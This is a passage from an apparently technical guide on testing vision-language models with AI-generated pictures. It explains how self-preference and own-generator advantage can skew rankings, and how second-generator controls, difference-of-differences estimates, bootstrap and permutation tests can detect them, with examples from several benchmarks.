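That difference could arise because a network interprets its own pictures more accurately than an outside model does, or because it misses failures that the outside model detects. Some evidence supports the outside model's scores, which had an average correlation of 0.716 with those of three human annotators on a sample of pictures from three of the networks. But the annotators did not check the networks' own answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from missed failures.

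Show-o, by contrast, ranked first when Qwen read the pictures but seventh of ten when each network read its own. It dropped because it answered "A" 89.2% of the time, whatever the picture showed. Since it barely used the pictures, being closely related to the generator could not help it.

In UniEval, each network is tested only on pictures it generated itself, so the ranking does not separate out any advantage a network gets from using its own pictures. Researchers could measure that advantage by also testing each network on every other network's pictures.

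### Changing the judge and changing the generator

To check for favouritism, evaluators often have a judge model from another company score the same pictures, which tests whether the ranking depends on the judge. A second-generator control tests whether the ranking depends on the image generator. It replaces the pictures with ones from another generator and keeps any judge the same. A benchmark that passes either test can still fail the other.

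*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks image generators by how well they combine several reference pictures into a new one. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions and used them to score the new pictures. The team then swapped the judge, having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer the same questions about the same pictures. The table shows the six highest-ranked generators.

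| Generator | Developer | Score from Gemini-3-Pro | Score from GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.4 | −2.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.2 | −3.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.4 | −2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.7 | −4.1 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.5 | −2.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.2 | −2.3 |

When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Google's judge, the top three generators kept their places and the next three changed order. Google's generators lost 3.4 points on average and OpenAI's lost 2.4. Self-preference would produce a gap in this direction, but ByteDance, which built neither judge, saw its two generators lose an average of 3.2 points, and their losses differed by 1.8. Any favouritism is therefore small, at least in the judges' answers. The swap could not reveal bias in the questions, because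 GPT-5.4 used Gemini's checklists.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on infographics, which combine charts with text and illustrations. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored ten generators on 30 test items. The judges' rankings were similar, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 between every pair. OpenAI's judge ranked its own company's generator, GPT-Image-1.5, fourth, one place lower than Google's judge did.

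Tang and colleagues also note that Gemini gave Google's two generators lower scores than the other judges did, and conclude that it does not favour them. But Gemini gave all ten generators the lowest scores of the three judges. Its scores for the eight generators from other companies were about 8 points below the average of the other two judges. For Google's generators, the gap was only 2.5 points for Nano Banana Pro but 16 points for the older Nano Banana. Since one gap was smaller than usual and the other larger, they are not a consistent sign of self-preference. Nano Banana Pro also scored around 90% with every judge, so the judges had little room to disagree about it.

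The high rank correlations are weaker evidence against self-preference than they seem. Gemini's scores for the ten generators ranged from 11% to 89%, so a judge could add a few points to a generator it favours without changing the ranking.

Neither swap shows whether a vision-language model does better with pictures from its own developer's generator. In both benchmarks the generators were the models under evaluation, and the vision-language models only judged them. In MDMR-Bench, 29% of the reference pictures are synthetic, and the team made synthetic pictures with Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, which the benchmark also ranks. Both judges scored results based on the same reference pictures, so changing the judge would not have removed any advantage those pictures gave the two generators.

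### Relatedness does not always help

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question about generators because it has language models write test questions and other models answer them. Eight models from different families wrote one set of computer science questions in English, and twelve models answered them. Six of the eight families did slightly better on their own family's questions than on the rest. Claude did 9.1 percentage points worse on its own family's questions, and Qwen3 3.1 points worse.

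Zheng, Luo and colleagues warn that a model family may write harder questions than others do, and their figures allow a rough correction for this. In the table below, the second column shows how much better or worse each family did on its own questions than on other families' questions. The third column shows the same difference for all twelve models together, so it reflects how easy that family's questions were.

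| Family | Own family's result | All twelve models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

The correction is approximate, because the figures for all twelve models include the family itself and cover only questions that a program could mark. Qwen3 wrote the hardest questions and did slightly better on them than their difficulty would suggest. Gemini's apparent advantage disappears once the correction accounts for its questions being the easiest. After the correction, seven of the eight differences are within about one point of zero. Claude's is still large, but it is based on one model's answers to 243 questions.

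## Running and reading the second-generator control

A second-generator control builds the correction for difficulty into the evaluation, because it shows how far every model's score moves when the pictures change.

### The procedure

The control works only if the generator is the one thing that differs between the runs. If the researchers also reword the questions or switch to a newer version of a model, they cannot tell which change moved the scores. For the mug-counting evaluation, the steps would be:

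1. Before making any new pictures, the researchers freeze the 500 prompts, the questions, the filter, the scoring rule, any judge, and the exact version and settings of every evaluated model. They also write down which models overlap with which generator, and how large a change they would treat as a problem.
2. They send the same prompts to the second generator, with the same picture size and the same number of attempts per prompt. They call the image generator directly, because a chat model placed in front of it may reword the prompt.
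3. People who do not know which generator made a picture check that it shows what the prompt asked for. They count the mugs and write that number in the answer key.
4. The researchers keep a prompt only if both generators produced a usable picture for it, and they report how often each one failed.
5. Every evaluated model answers the questions about both sets in the same period. Scores from an earlier run are a poor substitute, since a company may have updated its model in the meantime.
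6. The researchers publish each model's score on each set, along with the two rankings.

Step 4 matters because generators fail on different prompts. If the second generator cannot draw crowded shelves and the researchers drop only its failures, its set will have fewer crowded shelves than the first generator's set. Matching by prompt prevents this, although the remaining prompts will be somewhat easier than the original 500.

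*Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) used the core of this procedure on a benchmark for editing models. It replaced Qwen-Image with FLUX.2 Dev and found largely consistent rankings.

The list of overlapping models in step 1 should include every model from the generator's developer. When Mundra and colleagues checked MIMO-Bench for self-preference, they tested only Gemini-2.5-Pro and treated any advantage for newer Gemini models as a separate question. Both questions matter for a ranking that includes those newer models.

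### Choosing an independent generator

An independent generator comes from a developer whose models are not being evaluated. As far as anyone knows, it shares no parts or training images with the first generator. The first condition can be checked from company names, but checking the second requires reading technical reports.

Some generators contain a vision-language model. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's generator processes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, which people also use on its own. If Qwen2.5-VL is one of the evaluated models, it is being tested on images that it helped to generate.

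A generator can also have such ties to other companies' models. *MONET* (2026) presents an open dataset of images and captions, and trains a generator that processes prompts with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. At the start of training, 75% of the pictures were synthetic, and the captions came in equal parts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from InternVL3-8B. An evaluator who checked only who built the generator would miss its links to these three model families.

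The generator described in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) also has such links. About 48 million of its 374 million training examples (13%) are pictures from Z-Image, an Alibaba generator. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models captioned the images, and one of them removed captions that did not fit. This generator would not be independent in a comparison that includes a Qwen model.

Evaluators should look for links in both directions, because an evaluated model may also have trained on the generator's pictures, as Echo-4o did.

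The kind of link between the models probably matters too. In Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage, the score was 23.6% when the related model wrote the student's training answers and 5.2% when it only chose between pairs of answers. If images behave similarly, a generator trained on millions of pictures from another company's model is a worse choice than one trained on pictures that model only selected.

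When no good generator meets every condition, the evaluators can choose one with no known link to the models whose ranking is in doubt and report the links it does have. A third generator with different links would make the result easier to interpret.

### How a filter can bring the overlap back

Freezing the filter creates a problem if developer A's model runs it. Suppose an independent generator draws 1,000 correct pictures. A's and B's models each count the mugs correctly in 80% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. If A's model does the filtering, it rejects the 200 pictures it miscounts. On the remaining 800, A's model scores 100% and B's still scores 80%, so the filter has given A's model a 20-point lead.

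Real filters usually have a smaller effect because their criteria are looser than the test's. But the control may miss the effect entirely. If A's model filters both sets, its score rises by about the same amount on each, and the model just appears to be better at the test.

The remedy is to filter both sets again in the same way, using either people or a model whose developer has no entry in the comparison. The researchers must start from the unfiltered pictures, so if they deleted the first generator's rejects, they need to generate that set again.

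*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar selection effect in machine translation. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test sentences in languages with little training data, such as Bemba, and translate them into English. In one version, each model also had to write a reference translation for each sentence. Gemini's error score for Bemba was 8.49 without this requirement and 2.73 with it, apparently because the model avoided sentences it could not translate. Claude's score hardly changed, going from 4.07 to 3.89.

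The same experiments show why the judge should not come from developer A. When a separate scoring program judged the translations, each model placed 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank higher on its own test sentences than on the other models' sentences. When the model that wrote the sentences also judged the translations, the gain was 0.26 to 0.55 of a rank, and half a rank is a large gain when only three models are ranked.

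### A model of the scores

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, advises evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results. For a second-generator control, a simple one is enough:

Y(*m*, *g*) = μ + *s*(*m*) + *d*(*g*) + *a*(*m*) × same(*m*, *g*) + noise

- Y(*m*, *g*) is the score of model *m* on pictures from generator *g*.
- μ is the overall mean.
- *s*(*m*) is the model's strength: how far above or below the mean it scores on anyone's pictures.
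- *d*(*g*) is the effect of image difficulty: how many points all models gain or lose because *g*'s pictures are easy or hard.
- *a*(*m*) is the own-generator advantage. It counts only when one developer built both *m* and *g*, in which case same(*m*, *g*) is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- Noise is everything else, such as the luck of which prompts the researchers wrote, or a model's trouble with one generator's lighting.

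The difficulty term can be large. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), models scored on average 21.3 points lower on pictures from an older Google generator than on real images of the same 100 cultural facts, but only 1.7 points lower on pictures from a newer generator.

Taking differences removes the terms that are not of interest. Call the two developers' generators *a* and *b*. Leaving out noise, A's lead over B on A's pictures is:

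Y(A, *a*) − Y(B, *a*) = *s*(A) − *s*(B) + *a*(A)

The mean and the difficulty of A's pictures have dropped out, because both models saw the same pictures. On B's pictures, the lead is:

Y(A, *b*) − Y(B, *b*) = *s*(A) − *s*(B) − *a*(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the models' strengths as well:

difference of differences = *a*(A) + *a*(B)

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses the same kind of cancellation for models that judge medical answers. It compares the ranks several judges gave the same answer, so the quality of the answer cannot explain differences between the ranks.

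Larger comparisons may need an extra term for bias towards models from the same family. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model with this term to nine language models' ratings of 5,364 answers. They used human ratings to measure quality, and estimated separately how much each judge favoured its own answers and other answers from its family. In one of their illustrations, a judge gives 0.8 points for each point of human-rated quality and adds 0.25 to its own answers. An answer of quality 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and their families', while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

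Under the simple model, a difference in difficulty changes every model's score by the same number of points. This fails when the two sets differ greatly in difficulty. For example, if two models score 90% and 80% on easy pictures, their odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the first model's odds are 2.25 times as good. On harder pictures, the same ratio could give scores of 69% and 50%. The lead would grow from 10 points to 19 without any own-generator advantage. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating the calculation in log-odds, as DevBench did for code.

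### A worked example

Suppose the researchers test the three models on pictures from A's generator, B's generator and an independent one. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Pictures | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's generator | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| From B's generator | 70 | 72 | 64 |
| From an independent generator | 73 | 71 | 67 |

A's model leads B's by six points on A's pictures and trails by two on B's. The difference of differences is:

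(80 − 74) − (70 − 72) = 6 + 2 = 8 points

These eight points are the sum of two advantages, and the scores of A and B alone cannot show how to divide them. A's model might have all eight, or B's might. C's model is uninvolved, so it supplies the missing baseline:

*a*(A) = (80 − 70) − (70 − 64) = 10 − 6 = 4 points

*a*(B) = (72 − 64) − (74 − 70) = 8 − 4 = 4 points

Each company's model gains four points when tested on pictures from that company's generator. On the independent generator's pictures, where neither model has this advantage, A's model leads B's by two points. A's model is therefore the better one in this example, but its published lead of six points was three times its actual lead.

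Averaging A's lead over the first two sets also gives two points, (6 − 2) / 2, but only because each model gains equally from its own company's generator. If A's model gained six points from its own generator and B's gained two, A's lead would be eight points on A's pictures and zero on B's. The average would be four, twice the real lead. Averaging results from the generators of two companies with a stake in the result is therefore a poor substitute for using an independent generator.

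The estimate of A's advantage would be too low if C's model had also trained on A's pictures. If the researchers use several uninvolved models, they can average the results and see whether one model behaves differently from the rest.

### A swap that exposed an advantage

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the generator in a text benchmark. They tested how well 21 language models find faults in conversations. Each item has two conversations about the same document, and the generator plants a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. A model scores only if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

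OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the published conversations, and it came second in the ranking. The team then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write a new set and ran the same 21 models on it.

| Model | Rank on GPT-5.5's conversations | Rank on Opus 4.7's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. It also fits the definition of an own-generator advantage, because the answers are scored against a fixed key, which leaves little room for favouritism. GPT-5.5 may recognise evasive or disorganised replies by the same features it uses when writing them. The case closely parallels a vision-language model answering questions about pictures from its developer's image generator.

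The two sets differed in more than the model that wrote them. The published set had 652 items after human checks and the removal of the hardest 5%, while the new one had 107 items and no human checks. The team also kept the filter fixed, and GPT-5.5 had run it for the published set. If GPT-5.5 filtered Opus's conversations too, it may have kept some of its advantage, and its fall of five places would understate that advantage. The filter did not obviously favour GPT-5.5's writing, though, since it passed 87% of Opus's items (131 of 150) and 68% of GPT-5.5's (821 of 1,200).

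This experiment had no independent generator, so each model's rank on the other's conversations is the better guide to its ability. By that measure, GPT-5.5 is around sixth or seventh and Opus 4.7 is around tenth or eleventh. Neither the published ranking nor the swapped one shows both positions.

### What a rank correlation can hide

Researchers often sum up a swap with a single rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference *d* between a model's two ranks, and *n* is the number of models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives it as:

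ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Kendall's τ is the number of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2.

RankJudge's two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 and a Kendall correlation of 0.810. Without GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the correlations rose to 0.979 and 0.906.

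The correlation remains this high after two large moves because of how ρ is calculated. With 21 models, each unit of squared rank difference lowers ρ by only 1/1,540. GPT-5.5's move of five places adds 25 units and Opus's move of eight adds 64, which together lower ρ by less than 0.06. If the other 19 models had kept the same order among themselves, ρ would have been 0.94.

The 21 models form 210 pairs, and a τ of 0.810 means that 20 pairs changed order. Of the 39 pairs that included GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, 12 changed order (31%), compared with 8 of the other 171 (5%).

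A report on a generator swap should list how many points and ranks each overlapping model moved, alongside any overall correlation. Knowing that 19 other models stayed in place does not help a reader decide whether GPT-5.5 is better than Opus 4.7.

Rank changes can also exaggerate a small effect. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared 12 models' predictions on a benchmark and on real changes at companies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, yet Claude Sonnet fell from second to fifth. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had almost the same score, so a tiny difference could reorder them. Small score differences are less likely to explain the rank changes in RankJudge, because GPT-5.5's rating on the published conversations was about 196 points above that of the seventh-place model, with a margin of error of 65.

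A low correlation does not prove an own-generator advantage either. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tested models on questions about public policy. The ranking on questions written only by GPT models correlated at just 0.34 with the ranking on questions from a mixed group of writers. The paper treats this as proof of bias, but a small set of questions, or models of nearly equal strength, could also reorder a ranking. Results on models' own questions were mixed, with GPT-4o doing 7% better and Claude 15% worse.

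To judge whether a correlation is low, evaluators need to know how high it could have been. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this ceiling by drawing smaller random samples from one benchmark and correlating the resulting rankings. If two random halves of A's pictures agree at only 0.90, a correlation of 0.88 between A's pictures and another generator's is no cause for concern. In a similar check in RankJudge, random samples of 10% or more of its results reproduced the full ranking with a Spearman correlation above 0.95, so the second set's smaller size probably does not explain the drop to 0.917.

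Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, 2026) divide the observed correlation by √(*r*₁*r*₂) for the same purpose, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how consistently the two halves of each test rank the models. If the observed correlation is 0.85 and both tests have a consistency of 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.94.

### Paired resampling

The worked example gave an advantage of eight points, but another 500 prompts would have given a somewhat different number. Paired resampling, a form of the bootstrap, estimates how different:

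1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, take the pictures from every generator and the answers of every model.
3. Calculate the difference of differences from this new collection.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

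Step 2 makes the method paired. Some shelves are hard for every model, and this shared difficulty cancels out if each resample contains the same shelves for every model. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this by using the same 500 resamples to compare two ways of scoring refusals.

In the example, the advantage is 8 points, with an interval from about 0 to 16 if the four scores are treated as unrelated. The interval narrows to about 3 to 13 if the models' results on the same picture have a correlation of 0.5. The separate estimate for A's model is less certain, at 4 points with an interval from about −2 to 10. The researchers would need roughly 1,000 prompts to exclude zero from that interval.

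Resampling the prompts helps estimate how models would perform on other prompts of the same kind. NIST calls this generalised accuracy and notes that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on a fixed set of questions but not in generalised accuracy. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) resampled its test items 1,000 times to calculate an interval for the score each judge gave each model, after subtracting that judge's average bias.

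### The permutation test

A model may by chance do unusually well with a particular generator, for reasons unrelated to who built either of them, and adding more prompts will not remove this variation. A permutation test checks whether the models with developer overlap differ from the others by more than this variation would explain.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied the test to an earlier experiment in which five language models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then acted as selectors, choosing between a model's description and a person's. The results form three tables, each with a row for every writer and a column for every selector. The diagonal cells show how each model chose when the model-written description was its own.

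Żatuchin's October 2026 reanalysis used the same kind of formula as the model of scores above, but replaced image difficulty with the writer's general appeal, and strength with the selector's general liking for model-written text. In a complete five-by-five table, the own-model excess is the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of the other twenty. For products, selectors chose their own model's text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, an excess of 0.013.

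To test whether chance could produce such a number, Żatuchin shuffled the selectors' labels, so that GPT-4's column might count as Llama's, for example. Five labels have 120 possible orders, including the true one. If selectors do not favor their own model's text, the true order should not produce an unusually large excess. The *p*-value is the share of the 120 orders with an excess at least as large as the true order's.

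| Texts | Own-model excess | Orders with at least as large an excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.013 | 29 of 120 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | −0.010 | 89 of 120 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.054 | 8 of 120 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | 0.019 | 17 of 120 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

Over all three tables, the excess was 0.019, and 17 of the 120 orders gave an excess at least as large, so *p* = 0.14. The data therefore give no good evidence that these models favor their own text, although the models clearly all favor text written by models.

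The more common analysis, which treats each of the 21,828 choices as independent evidence, would have led to the opposite conclusion. When Żatuchin ran it, the excess appeared highly significant, at 3.9 standard errors from zero, but the cells of the tables varied about four times as much as that analysis assumes. An evaluator who tests three models on 10,000 pictures can make the same mistake by treating the answers as independent when they come from only three models.

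Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on this business. If models prefer the same texts, a single text can appeal to all of them. The counts behind the analysis are public, so others can repeat it. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier and were choosing texts, so the result is weak evidence about how accurately current models read pictures.

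The reanalysis also covers a smaller table from another team, in which four models each read a retrieved passage and a model-written one. The excess there was 0.148, and of the 24 possible orders, only the true one gave an excess that large. However, models also favoured text from their own family almost as strongly as they favoured their own text, and a passage written by a model tends to agree with the answer that model would have given anyway.

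### Why a null result from few models is weak

The number of models limits how small a permutation test's *p*-value can be. Three models have six possible orders, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, and even a huge advantage would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. With four models, the minimum is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is just under the threshold.

Many second-generator controls have only one overlapping model and a few uninvolved ones. The natural test is whether the overlapping model's score fell further than all the others when the generator changed. With three uninvolved models, that would happen by chance one time in four, and getting the chance down to one in twenty takes 19 uninvolved models.

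By this standard, RankJudge's panel was unusually good. Of the 19 models besides the two generators, 13 came from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The correlation of 0.979 implies that none of the 19 moved more than four places relative to the others. Opus, whose rank was expected on theoretical grounds to change, rose eight places.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Żatuchin calculated that the combined test had 97% power to detect an excess of 0.05 (five percentage points) and 80% power to detect one of 0.034. The null result therefore makes an excess of five percentage points unlikely, but the test could easily have missed an excess of two or three.

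Żatuchin also estimated the power of future studies with one table and a true excess of 0.05:

| Models, each as writer and selector | Power with 200 trials per cell | Power with 1,000 trials per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 81% |
| 8 | 86% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 98% |

More models help more than more trials do, as the formula for the standard error shows:

standard error = √((σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1))

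Here *k* is the number of models, *n* the number of trials per cell, *p* the typical share of choices, and σ the size of the quirks between particular writers and selectors. More trials shrink only the second term inside the brackets. With five models and Żatuchin's estimate of σ, increasing the trials per cell from 200 to 3,000 lowers the standard error from 2.5 percentage points to 1.9. Using ten models with 200 trials per cell instead lowers it to 1.6, with far fewer trials in total.

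Rank correlations have the same weakness. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite advice to use at least ten models. They use fifteen, and the standard error is still about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. With five models it would be about 0.5. Two generators would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six, so a perfect correlation between those rankings provides almost no evidence.

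A full table is also harder to produce for image evaluations, because it needs as many generators as evaluated models. Most researchers will have two or three generators and can more easily add uninvolved models. If they find no significant advantage, they should still report the interval. An estimate of 1 point with an interval from −5 to 7 is compatible with no advantage, but also with one large enough to account for A's entire six-point lead.

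## Checks on generated test pictures

RankJudge found an own-generator advantage in text. Researchers have looked for similar effects in tests where vision-language models answer questions about generated pictures, and mostly report none. But their checks differ widely in design, and few could have detected an advantage of several points.

### One generator and no comparison set

Mundra and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to draw the indoor scenes in MIMO-Bench and also tested Gemini models, so the image generator and some of the tested models came from the same developer. To check for self-preference, they ran a small pilot in which four models answered multiple-choice questions about one object in a crowded scene, such as a plant in a striped pot. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 47.7% right, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5, 47.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and 45.1% for InternVL3.5-241B. The team concluded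 that Gemini had no clear advantage on its own pictures.

Gemini-2.5-Pro did not lead, but results from a single generator cannot show whether pictures from its own company's generator raised its score. Those pictures raised its score by almost five points if it would have scored 43% on equally hard pictures from another company, but lowered it by two points if it would have scored 50%.

It is also unclear which model drew the pictures. If Gemini-2.5-Pro passed the prompts to a separate image model, as GPT-6 Astra does, the pilot tested a model related to the generator, not the generator itself.

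MIMO-Bench also contains photographs, which can serve as a rough second set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the same type of question in the full benchmark, for eight of the 22 model settings (the results include GPT-5 twice, with different amounts of reasoning).

| Model | Photographs | Gemini's pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 47.2 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 48.1 | −3.2 |
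| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 71.8 | +25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.5 | 73.0 | +27.5 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 52.8 | 49.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.7 | 47.0 | −0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 47.6 | 43.3 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6 | 50.6 | +12.0 |

The three other models from the pilot lost 2.7 points on average when Gemini's pictures replaced the photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.9, so by this estimate its advantage was less than one point.

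Counting gives a different result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on counting questions, which includes partial credit for close answers, rose from 37.3 on photographs to 56.1 on Gemini's pictures. That was the largest rise of the 22 settings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second largest. The 18 settings from other developers gained 8.5 points on average, although one Qwen model gained 16. The self-preference pilot did not include counting, so it could not have detected this. The evidence is still weak because MIMO-Bench has only 400 counting questions. It is also mixed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on the generated pictures than on the photographs when counting across a whole scene.

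### The jump in newer Gemini models

The two newest Gemini models gained more than 25 points on Gemini's pictures in the multiple-choice questions. Changes for the 18 settings from other developers ranged from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 12, with an average gain of 0.8. People scored lower on Gemini's pictures (85.7%) than on the photographs (89.3%).

Mundra and colleagues tested whether the answer options could explain the jump. They reran the questions with different options, reordered options, and deliberately biased options. The two models' scores never moved by more than three points. The team calls the result an anomaly and does not attribute it to real ability or to the generator.

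The self-preference check excluded Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro because neither had drawn the pictures, but both come from the generator's developer. Compared with the 18 other settings, Flash has an apparent own-generator advantage of about 27 points and Pro has one of about 25.

Generator exposure is a possible cause, and the timing is consistent with it. Google could have trained its later models on pictures from the Gemini 2.5 generation, but it had little opportunity to train the Gemini 2.5 models on them. Item contamination from the web is less likely because the team had not yet released the test pictures.

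However, the photographs mostly show outdoor scenes at about 2500 × 1500 pixels, while the generated pictures also include indoor scenes and measure 1024 × 1024 pixels. The newer Gemini models may simply be much better at indoor scenes or at pictures of that size.

A second generator could separate these explanations. The team had tried Grok-4 and Flux but rejected both because their pictures were less realistic, less varied and less faithful to the prompts. Flux would still have been a suitable control, because its developer, Black Forest Labs, had no model in the comparison. The team could have kept only the indoor scenes that both Gemini and Flux drew well. If Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored about 73% on Flux's versions, skill with indoor scenes would be the better explanation. If its score fell to around 45% while other models' scores held steady, the better explanation would be its familiarity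 with Google's pictures.

### A comparison between task types

*MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about motivation, was built with models from some of the families it later tested. To check whether this gave those families an advantage, it compared two types of task within the benchmark. Overall, models from those families scored 5.88 points higher than the others (95% interval 5.29 to 6.46).

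To see whether the lead came from the way they had built the benchmark, the developers compared its "Practical" tasks, which models had generated, with its "Definition" tasks:

extra advantage = lead on Practical tasks − lead on Definition tasks

They found no evidence of an extra advantage, and a permutation test led to the same conclusion. They therefore consider the models from these families stronger in general.

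The calculation is a difference of differences that compares types of task instead of generators. It is valid only if the Definition tasks are free of the suspected advantage. It would also miss any advantage from pictures that both types of task use, because the equal gains would cancel out.

### Two generators on two different tasks

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used two image generators from companies whose models they also tested. Their benchmark, VLMBias, contains pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models have to count the legs or stripes. All five main models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones, usually because they gave the normal number.

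Google's Gemini-2.0 Flash drew 91 animals and then added a leg to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o drew altered logos for five brands, and these logos appear on cars and sports shoes in the final pictures. The paper lists both generators for the logo task in its general description, but only GPT-4o in its check for a family advantage.

The table shows the percentage of correct counts. The last four models come from a separate experiment on the same pictures, and their developers built neither generator.

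| Model | Developer | Animals, from Gemini-2.0 Flash | Logos, from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pixtral Large | Mistral | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Alibaba | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Alibaba | 0.0 | 7.8 |

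Vo and colleagues concluded that neither company's models had a substantial advantage on their own company's pictures. They based this on each model's bias rate, which is how often it gave the normal number. On the logos, the rate was 88.7% for GPT-4.1, 98.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96.8% for Sonnet 3.7. On the animals, it was 100% for Gemini and Sonnet and 97.3% for o4-mini.

On the logos, OpenAI's three models scored 7.6% to 9.3%, several points above Gemini and Sonnet. This gap is consistent with an advantage on pictures from a model's own company, but doesn't establish one, because the task changed along with the generator. OpenAI's models may be better at counting stripes, whichever generator draws them. GPT-4.1 also had the highest score of the five main models on Google's animal pictures, so it beat Gemini even when the pictures didn't come from OpenAI.

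The size of any advantage depends on which uninvolved model serves as the baseline. o4-mini gained 9.1 points from animals to logos. That would be an advantage of 6.4 points over Sonnet, which gained 2.7, but a disadvantage of 4.2 points against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gained 13.3. Both baselines are legitimate, and the check gives no basis for choosing between them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every question about Google's animals, so the test was also too hard to show whether the model's familiarity with the pictures helped it slightly or not at all. Converting the scores to log-odds does not solve this problem, because the log-odds of a zero score are undefined.

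Familiarity would not necessarily raise scores on this test. Vo and colleagues mention that when they asked Gemini-2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four. A related model might share that strong bias toward four circles and be more likely to miss the fifth, which would lower its score.

The logo scores also depend on very few pictures. The five main models averaged 0.4% on car logos and 17.6% on shoe logos, so nearly all their correct answers came from the shoes. The benchmark has only 24 shoe pictures, from two brands, each in three sizes. A model that happened to read one brand's altered logo well could produce a gap of several points.

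The check supports the paper's main conclusion, that models tend to give the number they expect. Models from several companies made the same mistake on both generators' pictures and on pictures the researchers drew with code. To also test for a family advantage, the team would need both generators to draw both the animals and the logos. They would also have to consider that o4-mini suggested the animals and the logo changes before it took the test.

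### A swap that tested patterns of bias

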